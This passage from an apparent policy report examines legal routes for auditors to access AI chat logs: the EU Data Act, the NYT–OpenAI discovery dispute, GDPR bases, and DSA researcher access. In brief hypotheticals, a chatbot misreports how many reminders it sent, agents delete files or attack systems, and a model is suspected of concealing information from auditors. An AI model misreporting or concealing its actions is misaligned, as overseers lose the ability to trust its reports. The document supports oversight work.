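There is little evidence so far on how Chapter V works in practice. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* (2026), published in April, objects that the Commission wants to rewrite the EU's data-sharing rules before they have been tested. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, schedules an evaluation of the Data Act for 2028. The Act requires requests to be published online, so outsiders should eventually be able to count most of them.

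The Digital Omnibus would delete Articles 14 and 15 and introduce an Article 15a that allows requests only in connection with public emergencies. According to the recital on this change in the Council of the EU's draft of 22 June, the narrower scope is meant to simplify the rules, clear up ambiguities that imposed broader obligations on businesses, and confine requests to urgent, well-defined situations. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026), a German business school, describes the change as unproblematic because it would reduce the potential burden on companies.

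EDRi's *Improvements needed on the Data Acquis-related parts of the Digital Omnibus* (2026) argues that public bodies would lose access to data for health, environmental monitoring and market surveillance, and would have to rely on voluntary sharing or buy the data, often on terms that favour large providers. EDRi wants public bodies to remain able to request data outside emergencies, but with precise conditions in place of "exceptional need" and with independent oversight. For market surveillance, the loss may be smaller than EDRi suggests, since Article 16 already leaves compliance checks to other laws.

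The European Central Bank (2026) supports the aim of the change but has a practical objection. The ECB's ordinary powers to collect statistics mainly cover financial companies, so Chapter V is its only way to compel other companies to provide data, such as frequent price updates or figures on people's movements. It also finds the definition of a public emergency unclear, because many EU and national laws provide for declaring one. The ECB argues that once an authority has declared an emergency, a public body should not have to prove anything further to meet the definition. It also wants the threat of an emergency to be enough where a body's task includes mitigation.

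That last request matters for AI, since an agency might learn that agents can break into a certain type of control system before any agent has done so. The Council's June draft instead removes "mitigating" as a separate purpose and specifies that "responding" requires an emergency that is already under way and that an authority has determined or declared. "Supporting the recovery" covers measures taken after the emergency is officially over. These might include an inquiry into why an agent attacked, if the findings helped to restore services.

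According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the EU's data protection bodies want companies to share personal data in emergencies only if anonymous data are insufficient, and then only in pseudonymised form. In comments the Council of the EU circulated after its June meeting, Czechia asked to restore a deleted provision requiring the Commission to draw up a standard template for requests.

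If the narrowing becomes law, the cybersecurity agency could still ask for the logs of the attack on the water utilities, but the AI safety institute could no longer use Chapter V to find out how often agents delete files.

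## The court-ordered disclosure of 20 million ChatGPT conversations

In the winter of 2025–26, a US federal court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to newspapers and authors who were suing it. The court relied on its ordinary rules of evidence, not a data-access law. The judges had to settle three questions that the drafters of a log-access law would also face: how many records to disclose, how to protect the people in them, and how much weight to give the interests of users who had no part in the lawsuit.

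### From a halt on deletion to a sample

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. A court in Manhattan now handles 16 such copyright lawsuits together, according to National Law Review (2026). The newspapers want chat logs in which ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. That defence rests partly on showing that people mostly use ChatGPT for other things, so OpenAI has a use for the logs too.

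The first dispute was about deletion. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI asked the district judge, Sidney Stein, to overturn the order, but he refused in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. OpenAI later regained permission to delete, which its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes as restoring users' control over their private chats.

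OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations. It compresses older ones and must decompress them to search anything beyond a few details, such as the date. The two sides therefore negotiated a sample. The newspapers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and later asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, which the newspapers accepted while reserving the right to ask for more. In August, the newspapers chose the conversations from a list of metadata. The sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out business and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). It would therefore not include a record like the bookkeeper's, which was created through another company's software.

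In October OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations related to the plaintiffs' works, but the newspapers wanted all 20 million. Wang ordered full production on 7 November 2025 and refused to reconsider on 3 December, and Stein upheld both rulings on 5 January 2026.

### What the judges weighed

OpenAI (2025) argued in its appeal to Stein that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers does not make a conversation harmless. Someone's finances, immigration status or medical details remain private even without a name. The users could not object, because they were not parties to the case and most would never learn that their chats were in the sample. OpenAI also noted that AOL released the searches of 650,000 supposedly anonymous users in 2006, and two Times reporters identified one of them from the searches alone.

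OpenAI also argued that the newspapers didn't need most of the data. The newspapers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations related to their works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample. OpenAI offered to find these with search terms and n-gram matching, which looks for matching sequences of words. For the rest, it offered statistics from classifiers, which are programs that sort conversations by type.

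In *Order*, the 7 November ruling, Wang found that OpenAI had not explained why it was inadequate to de-identify the conversations and rely on the existing protective order, which restricts what the parties to the lawsuit may do with evidence they receive. Wang also cited a California case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a full sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily.

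In December, Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but found that three safeguards addressed them: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. Wang also considered the whole sample relevant, including conversations unrelated to news, because OpenAI's defence depends on how people use ChatGPT in general.

Stein could overturn these rulings only if they were clearly wrong or contrary to law. OpenAI relied on a 2010 appeals decision, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, which had stopped the handover of thousands of wiretapped calls because the lower court had not first limited it to relevant calls. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that Stein found the comparison unconvincing because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their words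 voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. Stein also found no legal authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome way of producing evidence.

The point about voluntary disclosure is fair for users, but it doesn't apply to the people they write about, such as the customer in hospital whom the bookkeeper mentioned. Neither OpenAI in its brief nor the court in its rulings paid much attention to those people.

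### Redactions, replacements and a motion for sanctions

OpenAI first delivered the sample on 15 December 2025. An AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, about 950 per conversation, according to News Plaintiffs (2026), a joint court filing by the newspapers. At a hearing in January, Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work quickly with less redaction, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). OpenAI delivered a less redacted version on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering facts. The newspapers complain that it still hid many of their names and web domains, which made it hard to search for their articles.

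They also allege that OpenAI changed the sample they had chosen, deleting more than a million of the selected conversations before it could produce them and replacing another 731,402 because of a processing error. They put the total at 10% in the filing, although these figures come closer to 9%. The newspapers argue that the replacements left the sample short of conversations in which ChatGPT looked up web pages before answering, which are the most likely to draw on recent journalism. An access law could reduce this risk by requiring the developer to copy the selected records as soon as the auditor names them.

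In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter that blocks the reproduction of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The newspapers say that OpenAI had collected and de-identified 78 million conversations by June 2023, and so had them throughout the dispute over the 20 million. In May 2026 OpenAI told the newspapers that they had been able to inspect this dataset since April 2025.

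On 9 July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" in Associated Press' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) and accused the Times of trying to invade the privacy of uninvolved people. The public version of the newspapers' filing blacks out much of the testimony it relies on, so outsiders can't easily judge who is right. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

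### How discovery differs from a standing audit

The newspapers obtained the logs through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Discovery gave them powers that no AI auditor has under the Data Act, because a judge could halt deletion, order a second attempt at the redactions and make an OpenAI employee testify twice under oath. The sample was also large enough for safety work on rare failures. At the one-in-a-million failure rate used earlier, a random sample of 20 million conversations contains 20 failures on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 2 in a billion.

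But discovery is limited to what is relevant to one lawsuit. The newspapers may search the conversations for copied articles and for evidence about fair use. If their experts noticed ChatGPT encouraging someone to stop taking insulin, the protective order would probably prevent them from publishing it, and they would have no mandate to find out how often it happened.

Discovery is also slow. The newspapers asked for logs in May 2024 and received a usable sample 20 months later, when the newest conversations in it were already 14 months old. That delay is acceptable for a claim about past copying, but not for an auditor who wants to know whether last week's model update made things worse.

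Litigation gives both sides a reason to exaggerate, because the plaintiff gains from finding fault and the defendant gains from obstructing the search. The judge also hears about users' privacy mainly from the defendant, which has a commercial interest in disclosing little. An auditor with a long-term mandate has less reason to exaggerate and could agree on a redaction method before any dispute arises. Unlike The New York Times, however, an auditor might become too friendly with a developer it sees every week.

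An EU court would have had to weigh privacy somewhat differently. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), a Swedish dispute over a building contract, one company wanted the other's staff register as evidence. The EU Court of Justice held that a court ordering such a disclosure must take account of the interests of the people whose data the document contains and consider whether less data, or pseudonymised data, would be enough. Under that test, the court would have had to address directly whether OpenAI's offer to search the sample itself was enough.

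### A colleague's illness

Suppose a deputy head asks a chatbot how to cover the lessons of the school's only Latin teacher, who has started chemotherapy and wants to keep it quiet. The chatbot drafts a notice to parents that says the teacher is absent because of the illness. The deputy head catches this in time, is alarmed, and agrees to let an auditor have the whole conversation.

The deputy head's consent covers only their own personal data, not the Latin teacher's. The conversation doesn't name the teacher, but someone could identify them from the school's website because only one person fits the description. The information is also health data, one of the "special categories" that the GDPR protects more strictly, along with data on religion, political opinions, trade-union membership, ethnic origin and sex life. Health data is a broad category, which the Court of Justice applied in *Lindqvist*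 (2003) to a Swedish church volunteer's web page that mentioned a colleague's injured foot.

The Data Act would not help the auditor here, even if a log-access law extended its rules to chatbots. Under Article 1(5), data protection law prevails over the Act where they conflict. Articles 4(12) and 5(7) allow the data holder to share personal data about someone other than the user with that user or a third party only if there is a valid legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and, for special categories of data, the conditions in Article 9 are met. Under Recital 7, the Act does not itself supply that legal basis.

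Under recital 34, a company that requests personal data about its staff or customers has further duties. It becomes responsible for the data under the GDPR, needs its own legal basis, and must make sure the people concerned know why it wants the data. If the school, rather than the deputy head, requested the record, it would have to make sure the Latin teacher knew why.

Recital 7 suggests that a data holder can still comply by anonymising the data or by sending only the personal data that relate to the user. Either could work well for a tractor with several drivers, because the holder can filter readings by driver. In the deputy head's conversation, both would mean removing the illness and the subject taught. The auditor would then see that the chatbot wrote a notice about an absent colleague, but would miss the failure, which was that it revealed a secret.

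### The legal basis that a log-access law would need

The GDPR requires a legal basis under Article 6 for any use of personal data, and also an exception under Article 9 for special categories of data. The table applies the main possible bases and exceptions to the Latin teacher's data.

| Basis or exception | Would it let an auditor read about the illness? |
|---|---|
| Consent: Articles 6(1)(a) and 9(2)(a) | Only if the Latin teacher gives it explicitly, and somebody would first have to work out who the teacher is |
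| Legitimate interests: Article 6(1)(f) | Not alone; it might justify reading ordinary personal data, but Article 9 has no matching exception |
| Legal claims: Article 9(2)(f) | In a lawsuit, but hardly in a routine audit |
| Research and statistics: Article 9(2)(j) | Possibly, if a law provides for it and the work really is research |
| Legal obligation and substantial public interest: Articles 6(1)(c) and 9(2)(g) | Yes, if a law creates the duty and adequate safeguards |

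An auditor without a statutory right of access could perhaps rely on legitimate interests to read ordinary records, after weighing those interests against users' privacy. But nobody can separate ordinary records from sensitive ones in advance. In a million conversations, some people will mention their health, religion or trade union membership, so the auditor needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR for the whole set.

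The last row is therefore the most promising for regular audits. Article 6(3) requires the legal obligation to come from EU or member state law, so a US statute requiring developers to share their logs would not by itself justify disclosing Europeans' data. Article 9(2)(g) requires the law to be proportionate to its aim, respect the essence of the right to data protection and contain "suitable and specific measures" to protect people. A single clause ordering developers to "give auditors access to logs" would probably fail this test.

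A legislature would have to define which failures auditors may investigate and explain why those failures justify reading private conversations. Investigating whether models help people build weapons or encourage suicide would be easier to defend than checking whether users like the tone of the answers. The law would also have to settle who may be an auditor, how long auditors may keep records and when they may read full text. A duty of secrecy and a ban on trying to identify anyone would be obvious safeguards.

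The developer's obligation is a legal basis only for handing over the logs. The auditor needs its own basis for processing them, and the most natural one is a public-interest task assigned to it by the same law, under Article 6(1)(e) of the GDPR. Article 10 also matters because some users describe crimes, and an audit of misuse would encounter such conversations almost immediately. Private bodies may process data about criminal convictions and offences only where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards.

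Normally the auditor would also have to inform the people whose data it received from someone else. Article 14 of the GDPR makes an exception where informing them would take disproportionate effort, and another where a law expressly provides for the disclosure and protects people's interests. The second is safer for auditors because they wouldn't have to show that the effort was disproportionate. It would also avoid notices telling people that someone they know had discussed their medical treatment, such as chemotherapy, with a chatbot.

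### Coded records and the SRB ruling

All this applies only if the records are personal data for the auditor. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, had asked shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular for comments. It sent some of these to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing the commenters' names with codes that only the SRB could link to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments.

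The court decided three points that matter for logs. First, a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, so there is no need to examine the content or purpose of each comment to establish that link. Most prompts that express a view would presumably also relate to the user who wrote them.

Secondly, pseudonymised data may be personal for the sender, which has the key, but not for a recipient that has no means reasonably likely to be used to identify the people concerned. Means don't count if the law prohibits them or if they would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. But the recipient must actually be unable to identify people, even by combining the data with other sources.

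The third point limits how much the second helps. The SRB's duty to tell people about recipients arose when it collected their comments, and depended on what the SRB knew, not on what Deloitte knew. An AI developer would be in the SRB's position. Even if coded logs were anonymous to the auditor, the developer would still be disclosing personal data. It would need a legal basis and would have to name auditors as a category of recipient in its privacy notice from the start.

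Replacing the account name with a code does little to prevent identification in the deputy head's conversation. If the record mentions the town and the school's only Latin teacher, the auditor can find that teacher without the developer's key. A statutory ban on identifying people would strengthen the argument that the auditor has no lawful means of doing so, but an auditor whose child attends the school could still recognise the teacher at once.

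The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal would write this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. It would also specify that information does not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient can identify the person. That addition goes further than the court's earlier case law, under which data are indirectly personal for a company that passes them to someone who can identify the people in them. An auditor who shared coded logs with a second auditor would therefore have less responsibility under the proposal than under current law.

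The proposal would also let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain recipients, which could give auditors a checklist instead of a case-by-case judgement. The EU's data protection bodies oppose the new definition because they think it narrows the concept of personal data. Accounts differ on whether the member states' October position keeps the old definition, but free text would remain a problem under either definition.

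### How much scrubbing misses

Researchers have studied how much personal data people put into chats, mostly using public collections of conversations. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah et al., 2024) examined conversations that ChatGPT users had agreed to share. It found identifying information where one might not expect it, in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People paste in a letter or a file and forget what it contains. The paper also found that tools that search for names and numbers miss sensitive subjects such as sexual preferences and drug use. Users who had not agreed to publication may well write more freely, so the rates in a developer's own logs could be higher.

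Even a good filter leaves many people's names in a large sample. If 10% of 20 million conversations contain a name and the filter removes it from 99% of them, 20,000 conversations still have one. Trying to remove every name also removes useful information, as OpenAI's 19 billion redactions showed. For example, a filter that removes every capitalised word will catch people's names, but also the names of newspapers, medicines and software that an auditor needs to see.

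Removing every name from the conversations would not be enough to protect people's privacy. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues gave an attacker a few harmless facts about a person and a set of records with identifying details removed. The attacker found the record that best matched those facts and read the rest of it. Microsoft Azure's commercial tool for removing such details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical texts. A colleague who knew that the Latin teacher was absent on Tuesdays could use the same method on the ChatGPT conversations.

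AI models have also made it easier to identify people from text. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how professionals use AI, with identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) took 24 of the interviews with scientists and linked six to specific scientific works, using ordinary models with web search. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) matched pseudonymous accounts on internet forums to other profiles of the same people. In their best result, the system found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of its guesses were correct. The best older method found almost none of the matches.

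These estimates are for scientists, who publish papers describing the same work as their interviews, and forum users, who may leave years of posts, rather than for ordinary chat logs. A single request for a pancake recipe identifies nobody. The risk depends heavily on whether the auditor gets isolated conversations or everything from one account under the same code. Linked conversations are much more useful for investigating misuse, since an attacker may spread a task over 50 harmless-looking chats, but they are also much easier to trace to a person. Even if only 1% of the conversations in OpenAI's sample were traceable, that would be 200,000 conversations.

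The recent results change which means of identifying someone are "reasonably likely" to be used under the *SRB* test. An auditor of AI models will always have capable models at hand. Ten years ago, a judge might have accepted that nobody would spend hours tracing a conversation, but would now have to ask why an auditor's software couldn't do it in minutes.

### Studying logs without reading them

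Giving auditors summaries instead of conversations could reduce the exposure. In Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues introduced in *Clio* (2024), a model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each cluster, again without private information. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final automated check screens for any remaining private information. Analysts then see a map of topics and their sizes.

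Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy in a test on artificial conversations with known topics. It has also revealed misuse that was invisible in any single chat, such as a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. An auditor could use Clio to discover kinds of use that nobody had thought to test for.

The protection comes from hiding rare cases, which are often the ones an auditor wants. If one badly configured business account caused all the failures, the minimum cluster size could hide them. The deputy head's conversation would probably be lost in a cluster about staff absences. The summaries also depend on a model correctly identifying what matters. In the bookkeeper's case, the chatbot sent four reminders but reported three, so a summary based on its answer would repeat the wrong number. If the developer's own model writes the summaries, an auditor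 who suspects that model of concealing information has to rely on summaries it wrote.

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It adds random noise to statistics so that the published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies it to chatbot logs, and also groups conversations and describes the groups. A common setting for simple counts changes the true number by an average of 2, up or down. An auditor who sees 100 reported failures can then be 95% confident that the true number is between 94 and 106. If the reported count is one, the auditor can't tell whether there were any failures. The method suits questions about frequency but is nearly useless for explaining an individual incident.

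Auditors could instead run their own programs on the developer's servers and take away only the results, as the cybersecurity agency could with the agent logs. EU rules for platform researchers formalize this approach as the secure processing environment. OpenAI did something similar internally for a 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT, running classifiers over a million de-identified messages that none of the researchers was allowed to read.

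The copyright case shows how an inspection can go wrong when the parties don't trust each other. The newspapers' experts had to inspect OpenAI's training data in a controlled environment, at first in a single room in San Francisco. The newspapers say that their experts were interrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week, that OpenAI refused to install some of their software, and that their programs and search results were lost from one machine. OpenAI replies that a change the newspapers had requested to the machine's setup wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that they only had to run their searches again.

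Outsiders also depend on the developer to tell them what its systems can do. In May 2025 an OpenAI engineer told the court that the company had no mechanism for searching a large set of logs for specific content. The newspapers allege that the engineer's later testimony showed that OpenAI had built and used such tools. OpenAI had also told the newspapers that it had no documentation explaining all the fields in its conversation logs. An auditor who doesn't know what a field means can write a query that returns a precise but wrong answer.

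If the developer runs the searches, it learns what the auditor is looking for, and the auditor can't check what the search missed. Data Privacy and Security Insider says OpenAI's offer to search the sample itself would shift control as well as reduce the burden, because OpenAI would own the index and the matching rules. An auditor would need to at least write the queries, keep them confidential and test them on planted examples.

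Combining methods would expose fewer people. Software could scan 20 million conversations on the developer's servers and flag 2,000 for an auditor to read in full. The auditor would also need to read some unflagged conversations to find what the software missed. If 3,000 random unflagged conversations contained no failures, the auditor could be 95% confident that the failure rate among the rest was below about 0.1%. There could still be almost 20,000 failures in the 20 million conversations, and ruling them out would mean reading many more private conversations in which nothing went wrong.

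## Researchers' access to platform data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online platforms, lets researchers study records of people who never agreed to take part. A regulator authorizes access to the data, rather than the user, as under the Data Act. Article 40 applies to very large online platforms and search engines designated by the European Commission, which at least 45 million people in the EU use each month.

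*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways researchers can get data under Article 40. They can ask a company directly for public data, such as posts anyone can read. For unpublished data, they must go through a regulator, which vets them first. Deployment logs are unpublished, so the vetted route is the closer model for AI auditing.

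### From application to reasoned request

Suppose a psychologist at a Dutch university suspects that a video platform shows ever more extreme diet videos to teenagers who have watched one. The platform's records would show whether it does. Since 29 October 2025, researchers' requests for such data have been governed by the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets detailed rules under the DSA.

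The psychologist can start with the platform's data catalogue, a public description of the data it holds, but may also request data the catalogue leaves out. The psychologist applies through an online portal. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, disclose who funds the project, declare that they are independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, and promise to publish the results free of charge. They must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it.

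The decision belongs to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority for the DSA, in the country where the platform is established, which is often Ireland. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish coordinator, was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated, according to its *Researcher survey report* (2025). The coordinator has 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons, to tell the psychologist why it can't proceed or to send the platform a "reasoned request". This request states which data the platform must provide, how, and between which dates.

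Recital 13 of the regulation lists data that researchers might request, including what individuals saw and how they reacted, changes to moderation systems, and tests of new features before release. The Data Act mostly excludes data from products in testing, so an AI log-access law would do better to follow the DSA on pre-release tests.

The platform has 15 days to ask for an amendment. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator then has 15 days to decide. Under recital 21, commercial considerations can justify stricter access conditions but not an automatic refusal.

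A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator may decline to take part, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. The platform can also go to court. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, warns that a platform may have to appeal as soon as the reasoned request arrives if it thinks the researcher isn't entitled to any data.

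If every step takes the maximum time and nobody extends a deadline, the psychologist waits about 33 weeks. The regulation doesn't require the platform to preserve the data in the meantime, and it recognizes that a platform can't supply data that no longer exist.

The DSA rules also aim to supply the legal basis that the GDPR requires. According to recital 30, Article 40(4) creates the platform's legal obligation, and the regulation meets the GDPR's condition for special categories of data. Researchers need their own legal basis, such as a task in the public interest. A court could still find the safeguards inadequate, but once the first requests go through, a legislature drafting a log-access law could start from tested wording.

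### Working inside a secure processing environment

The coordinator also decides how the psychologist gets the data. It can let the platform send a copy, but for records of what individual teenagers watched, it would probably require a secure processing environment. The psychologist would log in with a personal account, see only the data the request covers, and analyze it there without taking the raw data away. Operators of these environments commonly check results for identifying details before releasing them.

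The platform or a third party, such as a university computing centre, can run the environment. The coordinator must ask for documents showing that the operator guards against unauthorised copying, provides enough computing power, and records who gained access.

For AI logs, developers and auditors could disagree about who should run the environment. A developer worried about its reasoning traces would prefer to keep them on its own servers, but an auditor who suspects the developer of hiding something would object. A developer that runs the environment also keeps the access records, and the regulation doesn't expressly forbid a platform from looking at them. If a third party runs it, the developer sees less of the audit, but a second organisation has to keep millions of conversations safe.

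Other parts of the regulation deal with problems like those the newspapers had with OpenAI's data. A platform must provide whatever researchers need to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs. It also can't restrict standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research unless the reasoned request specifies the restriction.

### Applications, delays and fines since October 2025

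On the day the vetted route opened, AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated systems, announced a request asking Google how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read only AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the results. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* argues that the summaries take away traffic that publishers of reliable information depend on. Although the request concerns an AI feature, traffic counts would answer it, so no one would need to read individual searches.

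The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that the coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mainly for social media data. No researcher had obtained access yet. In *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, Brandstätter (2026) quotes a Commission official who described a difficult start but said national regulators were getting closer to granting access.

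Four months later there was still no approval. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarises a talk on 16 September by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before they even consider approving an application. By that date, the 80 working days had run out even for applications filed in mid-May. The coordinators must therefore have refused the applications, extended the deadlines or missed them. (Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access, which is hard to square with Weller's account unless they mean that it has applied.)

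Part of the delay probably comes from the paperwork. Applicants need a data management plan, an assessment of the risks to personal data, and security that meets international standards, and they must apply separately for each platform. Weller also called the data catalogues superficial, so researchers have to guess what a company records and then justify asking for it. Ireland's regulator published its guidance only in February 2026 (MLex, *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access*, 2026), almost four months after the route opened.

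Researchers and platforms also disagree about what counts as data. The DSA doesn't define the term, and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, finds that platforms read it narrowly, as aggregated and anonymised datasets. An AI developer could similarly offer a table of topics to an auditor who had asked for the conversations themselves. A log-access law could avoid this dispute by listing the fields of a log.

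The Commission has been tougher over public data. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million in the first decision to find a breach of the DSA. One of the three breaches was X's treatment of researchers. The other two were misleading blue checkmarks and an inadequate advertising archive, according to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. X had 90 working days to fix researchers' access and the advertising archive, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

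PPC Land's *European Commission fines X €120 million for transparency violations* mentions that the Commission had also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok on 24 October 2025 that covered researchers' access. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November 2026, describes Meta's binding commitments on another part of those findings, which concerned how users report illegal content and complain about moderation.

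Researchers may not be able to enforce their right of access themselves. Peers (2026) writes in *Digital Services Act* that case law has not yet clarified whether individuals can sue a platform for breaking the DSA or must leave enforcement to the authorities.

This record is a reason to vet AI auditors separately from their requests. A regulator could take months to check an auditor's competence and security once, then decide each request within days. Under the DSA, the psychologist would have to prove most of the same things again for the next project.

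### How the DSA route differs from the Data Act

| | Data Act, Chapter II | DSA, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who triggers access | The user | A national coordinator, after a researcher applies |
| Whose data the outsider gets | That user's | Those of any users the project needs, without asking them |
| Permitted purpose | Whatever the user agrees to, apart from some banned uses | Research on systemic risks in the EU and on measures against them |
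| Who decides disputes over trade secrets | The data holder at first, then an authority or court if somebody complains | The coordinator, subject to the courts |

The first two differences remove the main weakness of an opt-in scheme, which is that someone misusing a service can keep their records out by refusing. But other users can't refuse either, so much more depends on the coordinator properly judging whether access is necessary.

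The DSA limits how data may be used more strictly than the Data Act does. Under the Data Act, a farmer can share engine data for almost any lawful reason, but a researcher under the DSA may use a platform's records only for the project the Digital Services Coordinator approved. The DSA is more helpful on publication, because it requires researchers to publish their results. An auditor using the Data Act might face a dispute over whether publication was an authorised use.

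Under the DSA, a platform that wants to protect trade secrets has to raise the objection itself and persuade the coordinator, which considers how likely and how severe the harm would be and how far the conditions of access already prevent it. If a developer feared a small chance of a very large loss from leaked reasoning traces, a coordinator could give some weight to the size of the loss, but the natural response would be to move the traces into a secure environment.

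Many AI evaluators would not qualify as researchers. A commercial firm is unlikely to meet the definition of a research organisation, and an evaluator that OpenAI pays could hardly declare itself free of commercial interests in a project about OpenAI. A US non-profit institute might qualify because, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, applicants can be based anywhere. The Data Act does not provide for recipients outside the EU.

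Article 37 of the DSA separately requires every very large service to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditor the relevant data. However, the company chooses the auditor, and because the audit checks compliance with the DSA, it would not cover most of what Brundage and colleagues want a frontier AI audit to examine.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It is the first AI chatbot on the list of designated services, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, including by searching the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional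 duties, and the Irish regulator is its coordinator.

Search is only part of what ChatGPT does. If a 15-year-old asks it for a diet of 600 calories a day, it might answer from what it learned in training. If the teenager then asks where to buy diet pills, it might search the web. Only the second answer resembles what a search engine does, but the first could do as much harm.

OpenAI seems to favour a narrow reading, in which the DSA covers ChatGPT's search feature rather than the whole service. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU* said that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". Vermeulen and Lemoine put the number of search users in the EU at 159.1 million, only some of ChatGPT's users there. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging.

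There is a good argument for a wider reading. Article 34 requires a designated company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as one. Both answers to the teenager may come from the same model in the same conversation, and separating them would hide how one led to the other. In its announcement, the Commission names ChatGPT as a whole and claims powers to investigate related systems, but no court has ruled on the point.

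OpenAI could also contest the designation itself. Zalando and Amazon have tried this and lost in the EU's General Court, according to Peers, though their appeals are pending. OpenAI has said it is preparing to comply.

### Asking for conversations about diets

Suppose the psychologist now wants to know how often ChatGPT gives dangerous advice to people who want to lose weight. A decision on an application filed in early January 2027 would be due around the end of April.

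Eating disorders should qualify as a systemic risk. The systemic risks in Article 34 include harm to minors, public health, and physical and mental well-being, and they can arise from a service's design or its use. OpenAI must assess these risks itself, and its data catalogue should include data related to the ones it finds. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) adds that a company that identifies such risks will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. If OpenAI's own assessment named eating disorders, the company could hardly tell the coordinator that they were not a systemic risk.

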